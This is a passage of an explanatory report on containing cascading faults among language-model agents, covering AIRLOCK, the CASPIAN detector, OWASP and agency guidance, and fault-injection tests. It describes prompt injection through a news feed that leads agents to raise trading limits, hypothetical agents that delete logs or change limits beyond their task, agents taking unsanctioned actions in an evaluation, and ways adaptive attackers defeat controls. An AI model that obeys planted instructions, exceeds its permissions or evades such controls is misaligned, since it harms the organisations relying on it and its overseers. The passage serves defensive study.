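In every run with a fault, the model that read the corrupted booking accepted it. Without containment, the Qwen agents took 60 wrong protected actions after the alert, and the agents on Gemma and the commercial models took 75. With AIRLOCK in either mode, the agents took none on any of the six deployments. The home-automation software kept its own history of the lamps, which allowed a partly independent check. All 1,870 changes in that history matched a command that EdgeCitadel let through, and none of the 704 commands that EdgeCitadel held reached a lamp.

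When the planner had read the corrupted booking, full quarantine left all six questions unanswered. With the optimised cut, the assistant answered five correctly and got the one about the affected room wrong.

The cut worked less well in the earlier smart-home service, where the wrong schedule was in the assistant's memory. It stopped every wrong lamp command after the late alert but let through about 33 tainted answers per run, because the researchers had not classed replies as protected actions. Somebody has to decide in advance which actions to protect, and these should probably include replies if users are likely to act on them.

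### What AIRLOCK takes for granted

These results come from a preprint by AIRLOCK's developers, who also wrote the software that connected the rival controls to the test. The number of runs is modest, so the absence of leaks does not show that the risk is zero.

The proof and the main comparisons take the alert and its origin as given. EdgeCitadel can raise some alerts itself. It caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or its allotted time, but a false account number is neither kind of fault.

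Containment can fail if it starts from the wrong origin. In 36 further runs, the alert identified only a downstream symptom, and AIRLOCK and two simplified versions of it started containment there. All 27 runs of three workflows were clean, but none of the 9 runs in which the fault lay in the original plan were. That plan had fed other branches, which a forward trace from the symptom did not reach.

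The design covers agents that make mistakes or obey planted instructions, but not agents that adapt to evade AIRLOCK. It also requires every protected action to pass through the runtime. For example, if an employee copies the forger's account number from a report into the bank's website, the record will not include that action.

AIRLOCK also had trouble with large numbers of agents. In a stress test with 63, the central coordinator could not read the logs fast enough, whether the agents were spread over 16, 32 or 63 sites. At 63 sites, the logs typically arrived 52 to 91 seconds late. Only 1 of the 22 runs was clean. AIRLOCK never declared a fault contained when it wasn't and never released a hold too early, but it can't stop an action whose history it hasn't yet read. Zhan and colleagues put the present limit at roughly ten agents on three computers and suggest dividing the coordinator's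 work among several machines.

AIRLOCK does not repair the damage either. After a late alert in the smart-home service, the assistant gave no correct answers under any of the controls, because the wrong schedule stayed in its memory. A company would still need to roll back the memory and compensate for actions taken before the alert. Repair is also awkward because an agent that reads a tainted file to correct it becomes tainted itself. In the trial with the coding assistants, AIRLOCK recalculated its response 23 times during the repairs. Zhan and colleagues suggest adding a way for someone to declare a repaired file clean.

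### How CASPIAN looks for a cascade and its origin

Venkatesh and colleagues' detector, CASPIAN, might supply the missing alert because it checks for cascades while the agents are still working. After every turn, it updates a matrix of influences between agents. The matrix gives one agent's influence on another a high score if the first agent's activity helps predict the second's behaviour beyond what the second's own history predicts. This makes it less likely that two agents seem to influence each other merely because they share a task.

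The detector then tracks the two largest singular values of the influence matrix, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the dominant pattern of influence and of the next strongest. In normal work, λ₂ stays well below λ₁. In a cascade it tends to catch up, as agents begin to reinforce one another along several routes. CASPIAN issues a warning when λ₁ and the sum λ₁ + λ₂ both grow while the gap

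*g* = 1 − λ₂/λ₁

shrinks.

A busy but healthy team can also trigger a warning, so CASPIAN runs further checks. It confirms a cascade immediately if a strong enough route runs through the network and the pattern of influence has either changed abruptly or spread across several channels, such as messages and shared memory. Otherwise, it monitors the team for 1/*g* turns, rounded up. For example, if λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.75, *g* is 0.25 and the period is four turns. CASPIAN then confirms the cascade if the warning held for at least half of that period and there was at least one abrupt change or spread across channels. It identifies the origin as the agent with the most outgoing influence at the time of the first warning.

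Venkatesh and colleagues tested the detector on 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones, each in four frameworks, mainly with GPT-5.4. The table shows the results for one framework, AutoGen, with every detector set to raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of harmless runs.

| Detector | Attacks detected | Detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| CASPIAN | 87% | 79% |
| GUARDIAN | 63% | 50% |
| G-Safeguard | 62% | 48% |
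| A language model that reads the last ten turns | 61% | 44% |
| A language model that reads the complete log afterwards | 71% | Not applicable |

The results for LLM Debate, a framework in which agents argue about an answer, are less clear. The paper gives a detection rate of 84 per cent in its comparison with other detectors, but 72 to 76 per cent for each type of attack. The separate figures can't average 84, so the lower range is safer to use.

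In successful cascades, CASPIAN identified the correct origin 73 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the framework and the set of attacks. It is also meant to identify the agent that amplifies the fault most and the one that carries it between parts of the network. It identified all three agents correctly in only 33 to 51 per cent of cases. The monitoring added less than 1 per cent to the running time.

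### Could CASPIAN raise the alarm for AIRLOCK?

The two systems would fit together fairly well, because EdgeCitadel already logs much of the data CASPIAN needs and AIRLOCK accepts alerts from outside detectors. But nobody has tested the combination, and judging by the published figures, it would probably perform much worse than AIRLOCK does with perfect alerts.

If CASPIAN detects 87 per cent of attacks and identifies the right origin in 86 per cent of those, it would give AIRLOCK a correct starting point in roughly 75 per cent of attacks on the most favourable framework. AIRLOCK traces from a particular output or task, but CASPIAN identifies an agent. AIRLOCK could treat everything that agent had produced since the first warning as tainted, but this would hold back more healthy work. False alarms in 5 per cent of harmless runs would also interrupt healthy work.

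Slow detection may be the bigger problem. CASPIAN took 1.5 to 2.7 turns on average to confirm a cascade after it began. A turn in a successful attack lasted about 19 seconds on one set of attacks and 30 on the other, so the delay was very roughly 27 to 81 seconds. The smart-home service's assistant sent seven wrong lamp commands in just 15 seconds. Full quarantine at CASPIAN's first warning would save time, but many of those warnings would turn out to be harmless.

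CASPIAN would probably miss the forged invoice. The reading agent fills in a form and the records agent saves it, as they do for any supplier that changes banks, so the pattern of influence hardly changes. The company would more likely find out when the supplier called to say it hadn't been paid. Even then, staff could use the provenance record to find which payments had used the false account number. They could restore the supplier's record, hold the payments that had not yet gone out and ask the bank to return the others, while other suppliers were paid as usual.

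## What guidance and standards specify

The company can trace the forger's account number only if it started keeping a provenance record before the forged invoice arrived. Someone also has to choose, set and test the other controls in advance. Published guidance covers isolation, rate limits and some form of circuit breaker, but it mostly doesn't specify what should trigger a control, at what value, who may restart the work or how to test it.

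This guidance is voluntary. OWASP's list is a framework written by volunteers and industry experts, and the Australian Signals Directorate describes the guide it wrote with five partner agencies as general material rather than legal advice. A customer can still make the guidance binding on a supplier by contract, and it then matters whether anyone can check that the supplier has complied.

### OWASP's ten measures

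OWASP lists cascading failures as ASI08 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which it describes as a peer-reviewed framework with contributions from more than 100 experts. Its release post of December 2025 describes cascading failures as false signals that spread through automated pipelines with growing impact. The post names a real incident or demonstrated attack for six of the ten risks but not for this one, so it offers less evidence for cascading failures than for most of the others. The missing example doesn't show that cascades are rare, since clean logs make them hard to recognise.

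According to SC Media, OWASP also lists symptoms of a cascade, including rapid spread and spread from one customer's systems to another's. Either could be used to trip a circuit breaker. The forged invoice shows neither symptom, because the pipeline processes it at the usual pace and within one company.

The software developer Velida, in *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*, quotes the ten measures that OWASP recommends and applies them to a small health-data assistant of his own. In paraphrase, they are:

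1. Assume that the model, the tools and outside data sources will sometimes be unavailable.
2. Contain each agent with a sandbox, minimal permissions, separate networks and mutual authentication.
3. Issue short-lived credentials for each task, and have a program check every high-impact tool call against a written policy.
4. Put an independent policy program between planning and execution.
5. Have a program, another agent or a person check high-risk outputs before other agents receive them.
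6. Detect fast-spreading commands, and slow or pause the system when something unusual happens.
7. Limit the damage with quotas, progress caps and circuit breakers between the planner and the executor.
8. Compare agents' decisions with a baseline to detect gradual drift.
9. Before expanding any policy, replay the last week's recorded actions in an isolated copy of the system.
10. Keep tamper-evident logs of messages, decisions and results, with a record of where each action came from.

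Of the ten measures, the second covers isolation, the sixth rate limiting and the seventh circuit breakers. Only the ninth includes a number, a week of recorded actions. Engineers can apply the isolation measure without numbers, because they can check whether an agent runs in a sandbox and which permissions it has. "Pause on anomalies" is much harder to act on, because they must decide what counts as an anomaly.

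### Three mechanisms with the same name

OWASP's seventh measure does not specify what a circuit breaker between a planner and an executor would count. An earlier draft of the entry, in Henderson and Nagpal's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* (2025), used the term for automated checkpoints that examine each agent's output for meaning and policy compliance before another agent or a tool receives it. These checkpoints are closer to content filters than to ordinary software circuit breakers such as Velida's, which monitors calls from his agent to the services that hold the health data.

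In an example from the draft, a planning agent wrongly concludes that the finance department has approved mass refunds, and an executing agent then processes thousands of them. A company could install any of three safeguards and claim to have followed OWASP's advice, but the results would differ. A checkpoint that compared the claim with the finance department's records could stop the first refund. A breaker between the two agents could stop the refunds once an unusual number had gone through. A breaker that trips on failed calls would stop none of them, because every refund succeeds.

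### A breaker that might never open

OWASP leaves the settings to the developer. Velida, for example, uses the defaults of a Microsoft library, which allow three retries, abandon a tool call after 30 seconds and open the circuit breaker when 10 per cent of the calls in a 30-second window fail. A separate gateway, which the agent can't change, limits the agent to 100 calls a minute.

He illustrates the benefit with estimates, not measurements, for one assistant whose database starts refusing requests. Without controls, the agent might make 50 tool calls, each of which sends the whole conversation back to the model, costing about $2 in total. With controls, the breaker opens after the third retry, the agent tells the user that the data is temporarily unavailable, and the exchange costs about a cent.

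In this example, the circuit breaker that OWASP recommends probably wouldn't open even while the database was down. Velida's agent normally makes one to three tool calls per turn. If all three failed and the library retried each one three times, the total would be 12 calls, far short of Microsoft's default minimum of 100. If that minimum applies, the saving would have to come from the retry limit and the clear error message.

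An auditor relying only on OWASP's wording could not object to this, because the wording doesn't specify a minimum volume or require proof that the breaker opens. Velida acknowledges that his assistant has no token budget per conversation, no cap on tool calls, no independent policy program and no alerts for drift. The thresholds he suggests, such as an alert when more than half of the tool calls fail within five minutes, are his own. For a hobby project with one user, the gaps may not matter much.

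### Replays, logs and records that keep the old value

The ninth measure comes closest to a pass/fail test. OWASP wants a company to set limits on damage in advance and to expand a policy only if the replay stays within them, but it lets the company choose the limits. Velida sketches a version in which tool calls per turn may rise by no more than 20 per cent and errors may not exceed 5 per cent, but he hasn't built it because of the cost.

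Those limits would catch a change that makes agents loop or fail, but not a false value such as the forger's account number. The choice of data is also a weakness. If none of the 4,800 invoices handled in a 40-hour week (120 an hour) is forged, replaying them would not test how the pipeline handles forgeries, so the company would have to add some. Henderson and Nagpal's draft was stronger here because it called for deliberate faults and simulated attacks before an agent went into use.

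The tenth measure, on logs, would probably help the invoice company more, because containing a fault depends on knowing which work it has reached. OWASP asks for that kind of information, but a company can keep extensive logs and still lack it. Velida's assistant records which tools it called in each turn but not which answer relied on which result, so he couldn't trace a wrong number through later conversations.

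In the draft, Henderson and Nagpal also recommended append-only storage for agents' memory, in which new entries never erase old ones, along with checks on where entries came from and a way to return to an earlier version. If the invoice pipeline's supplier database worked like this, the old account number would survive the forger's change, and a reviewer could compare it with the new one. Append-only storage is not among the ten measures Velida quotes, perhaps because OWASP treats memory poisoning as a separate risk.

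In a revision of the draft, Henderson and Nagpal also warned that correcting bad data may not end a cascade, because agents may already have saved plans based on it, much as the smart-home assistant kept the wrong schedule.

### What the six agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by six agencies, begins by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Read strictly, this would rule out the invoice pipeline, because an agent that can send company money to any account on file is not low-risk. The company could comply by having agents prepare payments and employees release them.

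This restriction contains faults more reliably than anything else in the guide, but companies that already use agents for sensitive work need the other practices, which the agencies group by stage. During design, they want developers to give each agent a single function and to apply strict boundaries and controls to every handoff. For deployment, they recommend placing high-risk agents in separate domains and denying agents write access to logs. In one of their hypothetical cases, a user asks an agent that installs security patches to "clean up" the firewall logs as well, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. In a pipeline, an agent with that access could erase evidence of a fault it had helped to spread.

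In another hypothetical case, software checks permissions only once. An agent that sorts customer-support requests uses another firm's scheduling component, which received broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The system keeps relying on its earlier permission checks, and poor separation lets the attacker move on to agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking identity and authorisation again for every request, through a central policy program. That would have stopped this attacker, but the invoice pipeline's records agent would pass every check because it has permission to save account details.

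#### Pauses, restrictions and restarts

Several practices in the guide serve a similar purpose to circuit breakers, though it doesn't use the term. The agencies recommend monitoring that raises an alert or pauses an agent when its behaviour departs from set rules or a baseline. They also recommend predefined rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The operator decides how far, and for how long, behaviour must depart from the baseline to trigger an alert or pause. The guide doesn't specify who may lift a pause or what evidence of a repair that person needs.

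Two of the recommended defaults can conflict. The agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, but they also want a system to keep partly working when some functions fail. If the program that verifies account changes fails, the first default would hold payments to changed accounts, while a developer who followed the second might let them continue unverified. The company has to choose in advance which default applies to each function.

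Stopping in uncertain cases also depends on the agent recognising the uncertainty. In the invoice example, the reading agent finds a new account number printed clearly on the page, so it has no reason to stop.

#### Limits on resources

The agencies recommend rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious workflows. A rate limit is the wrong tool for interrupting long-running tasks, as the slow nine-day exchange in *Agents of Chaos* showed. The agencies also ask for delegations that expire, which would help if expiry stopped the work the agent had already delegated.

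The guide gives no example rate or budget. It also doesn't suggest what to count, although that choice determined whether a limit saved the invoice company any money.

#### Approval and second opinions

The agencies are most specific about responsibility when they discuss human approval. They advise that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need it. Operators should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require approval where an error would have serious consequences, such as for system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The agencies don't list changes to bank details, but these would meet the same criteria because a payment to a forger is expensive and hard to reverse.

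A case in Henderson and Nagpal's draft shows why agents shouldn't control the limits that apply to them, since a limit gives little protection if an agent acting on false information can change it. An attacker hides instructions in a financial news feed, and a market-analysis agent passes on false information. A risk agent responds by raising the firm's trading limits, other agents approve and carry out larger trades, and the compliance monitor finds no violation because every trade is within the new limits. The six agencies recommend constraints that agents can't override and recommend barring agents from changing their own privileges, though in the draft's case the risk agent changes limits that apply to other agents.

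For decisions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest that several agents approve an action together, and for high stakes they add a person. They also recommend that redundant agents check one another's outputs. Neither measure helps much when the agents share blind spots or all rely on the same forged invoice. The guide's practice of confirming the critical parts of an output against several sources is more useful here. It would stop the payment if one of those checks was a call to the supplier on the telephone number held before the change.

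#### Return to a known state

The agencies recommend having a way to return agents to earlier, known-good behaviour when they become unpredictable. This would help after a faulty update to a model or its instructions. It wouldn't restore a supplier's record or recover a payment, so the invoice company would also need a saved copy of its data and an agreed procedure with its bank. The guide also calls for tested procedures to detect, contain and recover from a compromised agent, and a company could include these steps in them.

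### When another organisation owns the next agent

Nearly all of these measures assume that one operator can pause any agent, read any log and withdraw any permission. Reid and colleagues instead ask who can act on each risk. Their report is meant to help an organisation identify how much governance its agents share with others, choose controls that work at that level and decide whether to deploy at all. The risks accumulate from one level to the next, so a company whose agents deal with a supplier's agents has all the problems of an internal pipeline plus new ones, such as conflicting incentives.

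In the invoice example, the company can isolate its own reading agent without asking anyone. It would need an agreement to pause the supplier's agent, and it would need the bank's logs to trace the false account number into the bank's systems. The agencies advise denying access to any agent that isn't in a trusted registry, but several firms would also have to agree on who keeps the registry and who may remove an agent from it. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity as one of the gaps that must be filled for their own controls to work.

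A shared protocol can carry a command between firms without giving anyone the authority to issue it. The command may also be too narrow. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, using A2A to cancel a single agent was often too narrow.

Reid and colleagues' report describes where coordination is missing but makes no policy recommendations, leaving policymakers to judge whether to intervene. It has no legal force.

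### The specifications side by side

The table covers the controls that OWASP and the six agencies recommend. Both sets of recommendations are voluntary. The OWASP rows follow the ten measures as Velida quotes them. "Not stated" marks an empty cell.

| Document | Control | Trigger | Threshold | Who may restart | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Isolation | Always active | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not stated |
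| OWASP | Slowing or pausing | Fast-spreading commands, anomalies | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OWASP | Quotas, progress caps and circuit breakers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A week's replay before expanding a policy, with limits the company sets |
| Six agencies | Isolation | Always active | Not applicable | Not applicable | Regular checks of whether agents can bypass barriers |
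| Six agencies | Pauses and restricted permissions | Unexpected behaviour, departure from rules or a baseline | Not stated | Not stated | Simulated attacks and failures, no pass mark |
| Six agencies | Rate limits | Long-running tasks, malicious workflows | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Six agencies | Human approval | Actions where an error is costly | Set by the designer or operator | A person approves each action | Regular checks of whether agents can bypass approval |

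By comparison, the US rules for a market-wide trading halt specify which index is used, how far it must fall, how long trading pauses and the time of day after which the halt no longer applies.

Other documents may fill some of these cells. The six agencies refer readers to EN 304 223, baseline security requirements for AI from the European standards body ETSI, and to several publications of NIST, the US standards institute. Henderson and Nagpal's draft connects cascading failures to four parts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and extends one of them, on performance monitoring, to detecting cascades. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard, which would be a natural place for triggers and tests. The agencies consider the relevant standards immature.

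### Should guidance contain the numbers?

There are good reasons for leaving the numbers out. Velida's assistant makes a few tool calls per turn, while the invoice pipeline handles thousands of handoffs a day, so one threshold is unlikely to suit both. People also tend to adopt numbers from widely read guidance as defaults, even in systems where those numbers disable the control, as Microsoft's minimum of 100 calls can. A universal threshold published today would also be largely a guess, because there is little evidence for better numbers. The six agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible".

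However, the empty cells also let a company satisfy the wording with a control that does nothing, and neither its customers nor its own managers would find out before an incident. Knight Capital would have passed a check that required only that it have a limit, although its limit had no connection to the router.

These two positions conflict only if guidance has to set the same number for everyone. It could instead require each operator to write down its own trigger, threshold and restart rule, and to show in a test that the control works. SEC Rule 15c3-5 takes roughly this approach by having brokers set their own limits and certify their controls every year. Knight was subject to that rule and still failed, which suggests that testing controls matters more than certifying them.

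Of the gaps in the table, the lack of guidance on restarting seems the hardest to justify. The right threshold depends on traffic, but nearly every pipeline needs a named person who can lift a pause and a rule about what that person must check first. Without being tailored to a particular system, guidance could recommend both, as well as a test in which someone deliberately causes the fault and confirms that the control responds.

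The invoice company could fill in its own row as follows. The control is a hold in the program between the payment agent and the bank. A single payment triggers it if the supplier's account has changed since the last payment to that supplier. An employee in the finance department may release the payment after calling the supplier at the number on file before the change, but no agent can release it or edit the rule. Once a month, and after every model update, someone sends a forged invoice for a test supplier through the pipeline and confirms that no payment order reaches the bank. An auditor could check each of these statements in an afternoon.

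## How containment has been tested on language-model agents

The monthly forged invoice is a simple case of fault injection, in which a tester puts a known fault into a system and measures the effects. Because the tester knows where and when the fault started, they can trace differences from a normal run to it. Waiting for real faults would teach the company less, since many are rare or depend on exact timing, and some are too dangerous to allow in a live system.

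By 1990, engineers were already testing computer systems by deliberately introducing faults, according to Zhou and colleagues. Early tools imitated hardware errors in memory and processors, and later ones lost, delayed or duplicated messages between programs. In chaos engineering, which Basiri and colleagues described in 2016, engineers cause controlled faults in a live service to check that it withstands them. For a payment pipeline, testing a copy connected to a dummy bank is safer, because an uncontained fault in the live system could send real money to a stranger.

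In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues altered messages after one agent sent them and before the next read them. They then checked whether each fault had reached its target. Of 16,200 planned faults, 318 did not, and the researchers excluded those runs, since a control can't be tested without a fault. They also paired faulty runs with clean runs of the same task, because agents fail some tasks even without injected faults. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that records injected faults in the same log as normal work. The tool logs a delayed handoff as a handoff, with a note that the tester delayed it.

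### Five measures and how to game them

A containment test needs several measures, because a control can score well on one at the expense of another.

| Measure | Definition | How a bad control can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The agents, records and outside actions that the fault affects | Stop all work |
| Time to containment | The time from the fault's entry until tainted work can no longer trigger a protected action | Start the clock at the alert |
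| Escaped protected actions | Protected actions that tainted work triggers anyway | Face only faults it was built to recognise |
| Healthy work kept | The share of unaffected work that finishes correctly, compared with a clean run | Never intervene |
| Needless stops | Stops with no real fault behind them | Count every stop as a success |

Measured containment time can depend heavily on when the measurement starts. In a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, the institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and isolated the machines within an hour. That hour excludes the time before detection, which would probably be much longer for a forged invoice.

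Tests also have to measure how far a fault spreads separately from the final result. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, a team of agents with a second route for evidence completed every task despite the injected faults, but in 97.2 per cent of those runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence.

One test mistakenly counted needless stops as successes. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tested a program that checks handoffs against a written contract and can halt the pipeline when it finds a violation. The test covered six workflows, including one that ran from a sales lead to an invoice, and the first version of the paper reported better scores in all six. An audit found that three of the scoring programs had counted any early halt as a caught defect. Elina reviewed all 94 halts by hand and found that 35 were false alarms. If halts without a confirmed defect count as failed work, four of the six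 workflows did worse with the checks than without them. In the invoice workflow, a reported gain of 26.5 per cent became a loss of 15.9 per cent. Elina traced the false alarms to bugs in the checking program and fixed them, but published the correction before running a new live test.

### OrchestraBench and the length of the chain

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far five kinds of fault spread. The researchers took the faults from MAST, a catalogue of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, and wrote them into the prompts of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent worked through a chain of sums in which each stage needed the previous result. The researchers then presented the same sums as a loan application that passed through four roles, from intake officer to approval manager. They tested each fault in 30 runs of each version.

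| Injected fault | Correct final result, sums | Correct final result, loan | Later stages corrupted, sums | Later stages corrupted, loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error | 100% | 70% | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Unclear instructions for a sub-task | 30% | 40% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| False information in the context | 0% | 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Conflicting outputs from sub-agents | 0% | 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Acting too early | 0% | 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

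When a tool failed in the chain of sums, the agent did the calculation itself. It never recovered from the last three faults, and automatic retries only repeated them and delayed their detection. A stronger model, Opus 4.8, did little better on the sums. It recovered from conflicting outputs in 10 per cent of runs and never from the other two faults.

Chen and colleagues then varied the chain from three to seven stages. Tool errors never spread, but the other faults corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in the three-stage chain and 4.67 in the seven-stage chain, or about 0.9 more for each stage added.

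This growth is less informative than it looks because the set-up partly builds it in, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each stage needs the previous result, so a wrong number makes all the later ones wrong unless the agent notices it. One agent also did all the work, so the experiment had no handoffs between separate agents. However, the model calls for the whole project cost about $4, so companies could easily afford similar tests on their own pipelines.

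### The value of a trusted number

*OrchestraBench* compared routers, which decide how to handle each task, in a seven-stage chain. A fault corrupted an average of 4.6 later stages when the router used simple rules or automatic retries, but only 0.83 when it was a language model. However, at the faulty stage, the researchers had given the model the correct value from the previous stage and permission to fix any discrepancy.

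When Chen and colleagues withheld that trusted value in a separate test on the shorter chain, the recovery rate fell from 67 to 8 per cent, about the same as with simple rules. They conclude that most of the benefit came from the trusted value. They didn't repeat the seven-stage test without it, but the reduction there probably has the same cause.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, reached a similar result by another method. Their pipeline solved arithmetic word problems in four stages, and each stage normally saw only the previous stage's output. They made the first stage pass on a wrong number and varied which later stages could read the original problem. With Qwen3-14B, the pipeline kept 37 per cent of its fault-free accuracy when no later stage could see the problem and 69 per cent when all three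 could. Showing the problem only to the stage right after the fault produced the full gain.

They also added an inspector to check the work. Inspectors given the problem raised accuracy by 36 to 61 percentage points more than inspectors that weren't. With two of the four models, inspectors that weren't given it changed no answers. Not having the problem may also explain why reviewers failed in some earlier experiments, since they received only other agents' output.

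The models were small, and three of the four solved more problems in a single call than in the strict pipeline, even without a fault. The percentages may therefore differ for stronger models. The original input could also be trusted in these experiments, whereas the forged invoice is itself the source of the fault. The trusted value would have to be the supplier's old account number, from a record that no agent can change.

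### Direct tests of breakers, rate limits and budgets

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a threshold circuit breaker between language-model agents stops false claims or planted instructions. Existing tests cover overload, failed calls and overspending, which these controls already handle in ordinary software.

In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) tested the most complete combination of containment measures. After 3 of their 11 coding agents crashed while sharing a model-provider account, they built a program that manages all the agents' requests. It enforces rate limits and token budgets, allows fewer simultaneous requests when errors appear, and retries failed requests. Its circuit breaker opens when at least half of the requests in a window of 20 fail, then admits one trial request after ten seconds.

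In simulations with ten or more agents, 72 to 100 per cent of the agents failed without the program and at most 18 per cent failed with it. In a replay of the original incident, 82 per cent still failed when the only protection was a cap on simultaneous requests, and retries made the biggest difference. Both the agents and the provider were simulated. The agents stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from, so agents that already retry by themselves would probably gain less.

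*Agent Harness Awareness* (2026) describes a smaller test with real models and a live connection. The researchers slowed one route to a service by 300 milliseconds, broke its connection or made it return an error. A monitor sent three requests along each route, and its breaker opened if all three failed. Models from three families then chose a route. Each request had two seconds to finish, so the delay would not have opened the breaker. The test covered 27 decisions, one for each combination of model family, fault and experimental condition, which is too few to establish how reliably such a breaker helps.

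Maat also has a circuit breaker for agents that fail persistently. Elina tested it separately from the six workflows, which mainly tested Maat's other checks, so the workflow results are not evidence that the breaker works. A useful test of the breaker would include an agent that gets one task in ten wrong, because occasional failures are harder to detect than persistent ones.

The evidence for budgets is better. Khan ran 160 live tests with varying amounts of randomness in the models' output, and the budget program never exceeded its cap or refused a call it should have allowed. For a single agent, a four-line counter prevented overspending equally well. The results show that software can enforce a spending cap, but not that the cap prevents harm.

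Controls that work against failed calls may do nothing against false content. Zhou and colleagues compared two kinds of protection on 106 failed runs. Resending lost messages and removing duplicates rescued 68 per cent of the runs, and checking the evidence and fetching it again rescued the other 32 per cent. No run could be rescued by both. This is probably because some faults are easier to detect than others. In their main experiment, a missing final handoff always produced an immediate sign of failure, but 76 per cent of the failures caused by incomplete messages produced none.

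There is little production data, and most of it describes failures that controls missed. The personal-assistant system in *When Errors Become Narratives* had circuit breakers, but its silent failures raised no useful alarm, and a person reading the output caught most of them. Because the study selected failures that had escaped the monitoring, it can't show how many others the breakers stopped. Khan's catalogue of overspending and the code search by Hou and colleagues show that caps are often missing or badly placed, but not how well they work when present. There don't seem to be any figures on how often breakers between agents open in production, or how often they are right to open.

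### From simulation to a pilot

A company therefore has to test its own pipeline. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 report by Australia's Gradient Institute, recommends testing in four stages, with the harm a failure could do increasing gradually. The table applies these stages to the invoice pipeline.

| Stage | Set-up | What it can establish | What it can miss |
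|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agents process invented invoices in simplified surroundings | Which faults spread, and by which routes | Effects of messy documents, extra tools or long use |
| Sandbox | A full copy has realistic records and a dummy bank | Whether the controls work as configured | Anything the copy leaves out |
| Pilot | The pipeline pays a few real suppliers while staff check its work | Whether the earlier results hold for real invoices | Problems that the extra checking hides |
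| Monitored deployment | The pipeline pays all suppliers | How often known failures occur | Failures that leave no sign |

If two stages give different results, the institute advises finding out why before moving on. It also warns that changing an agent's instructions or tools effectively creates a different agent, so earlier results may no longer apply. To test for rare failures, it recommends inserting a malfunctioning agent rather than repeating ordinary runs, which might never produce the failure within a company's budget.

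### Drills for stopping a whole team

These stages mostly test whether a pipeline keeps faults from spreading, but the company also needs to know whether the pipeline stops on command. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, published in November 2026, proposes a stand-down drill. The organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and have stopped acting. The access check matters because an agent may agree to stop while its software can still use the tools.

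The article recommends that organisations run the drill while agents work as a team. It cites the attack on Hugging Face, because tests of one agent at a time could miss what OpenAI's agents did together there.

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a drill in which an employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a vendor message and an account update that wait in a queue. Halfway through, the employee withdraws permission. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the login details became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. Tsipursky does not accept a green light on a dashboard as proof. Eurasia Review adds a time limit, since a stop that takes effect after the harmful action is useless.

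All three are opinion articles, not reports of completed drills, but the checks they describe are concrete and easy to run. They also cover a weakness that Zhan and colleagues found in practice: cancelling the faulty agent often left others acting on its output. But a drill begins with someone ordering a stop, so it can't show whether anyone would notice a forged invoice in time to order one.

### What 54 clean runs can prove

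Some controls in the AIRLOCK tests let no harmful action through in 54 runs. If a control's true escape rate is *p*, the chance that 54 independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)⁵⁴. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/54) ≈ 0.054.

The control could therefore still fail up to about 5.4 per cent of the time. At that rate, a company that received one forged invoice a week would pay nearly three of them a year. It would take 299 clean runs to lower the limit to 1 per cent, and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1 per cent.

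The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the 54 runs were 18 different situations repeated three times each, and the repeats almost always agreed, the evidence would be closer to that from 18 runs, and the limit would be about 15 per cent. The calculation also covers only faults like the ones the tester injected, so 54 clean runs with a wrong device schedule give no limit for forged invoices.

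The Gradient Institute suggests multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for a less realistic simulation. If the observed rate is zero, the product is also zero, so it makes more sense to multiply the 5.4 per cent limit. With a factor of three, a company would plan for an escape rate of about 16 per cent.

### Attackers who learn from failure

Even that may be too optimistic against a determined attacker, because an attacker looks for cases where the control fails. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, for example, false claims that rarely succeeded when stated plainly usually succeeded when presented as company policy. A tester who used only plain claims would have concluded that most of the systems hardly needed a defence.

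An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better.

Defences can also fit the test too closely. The extra filter in *Signed but Not Safe* uses word lists drawn from the test's own attacks, so it might well miss an attacker who chose other words. A forger who knew about the invoice company's 30-day payment limit could simply wait. The screening layer's 89 per cent success rate and AIRLOCK's clean runs both come from tests with fixed attacks or faults, so they are best read as upper limits on how well those defences would do against someone who adapts.

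### A convincing test of the invoice pipeline

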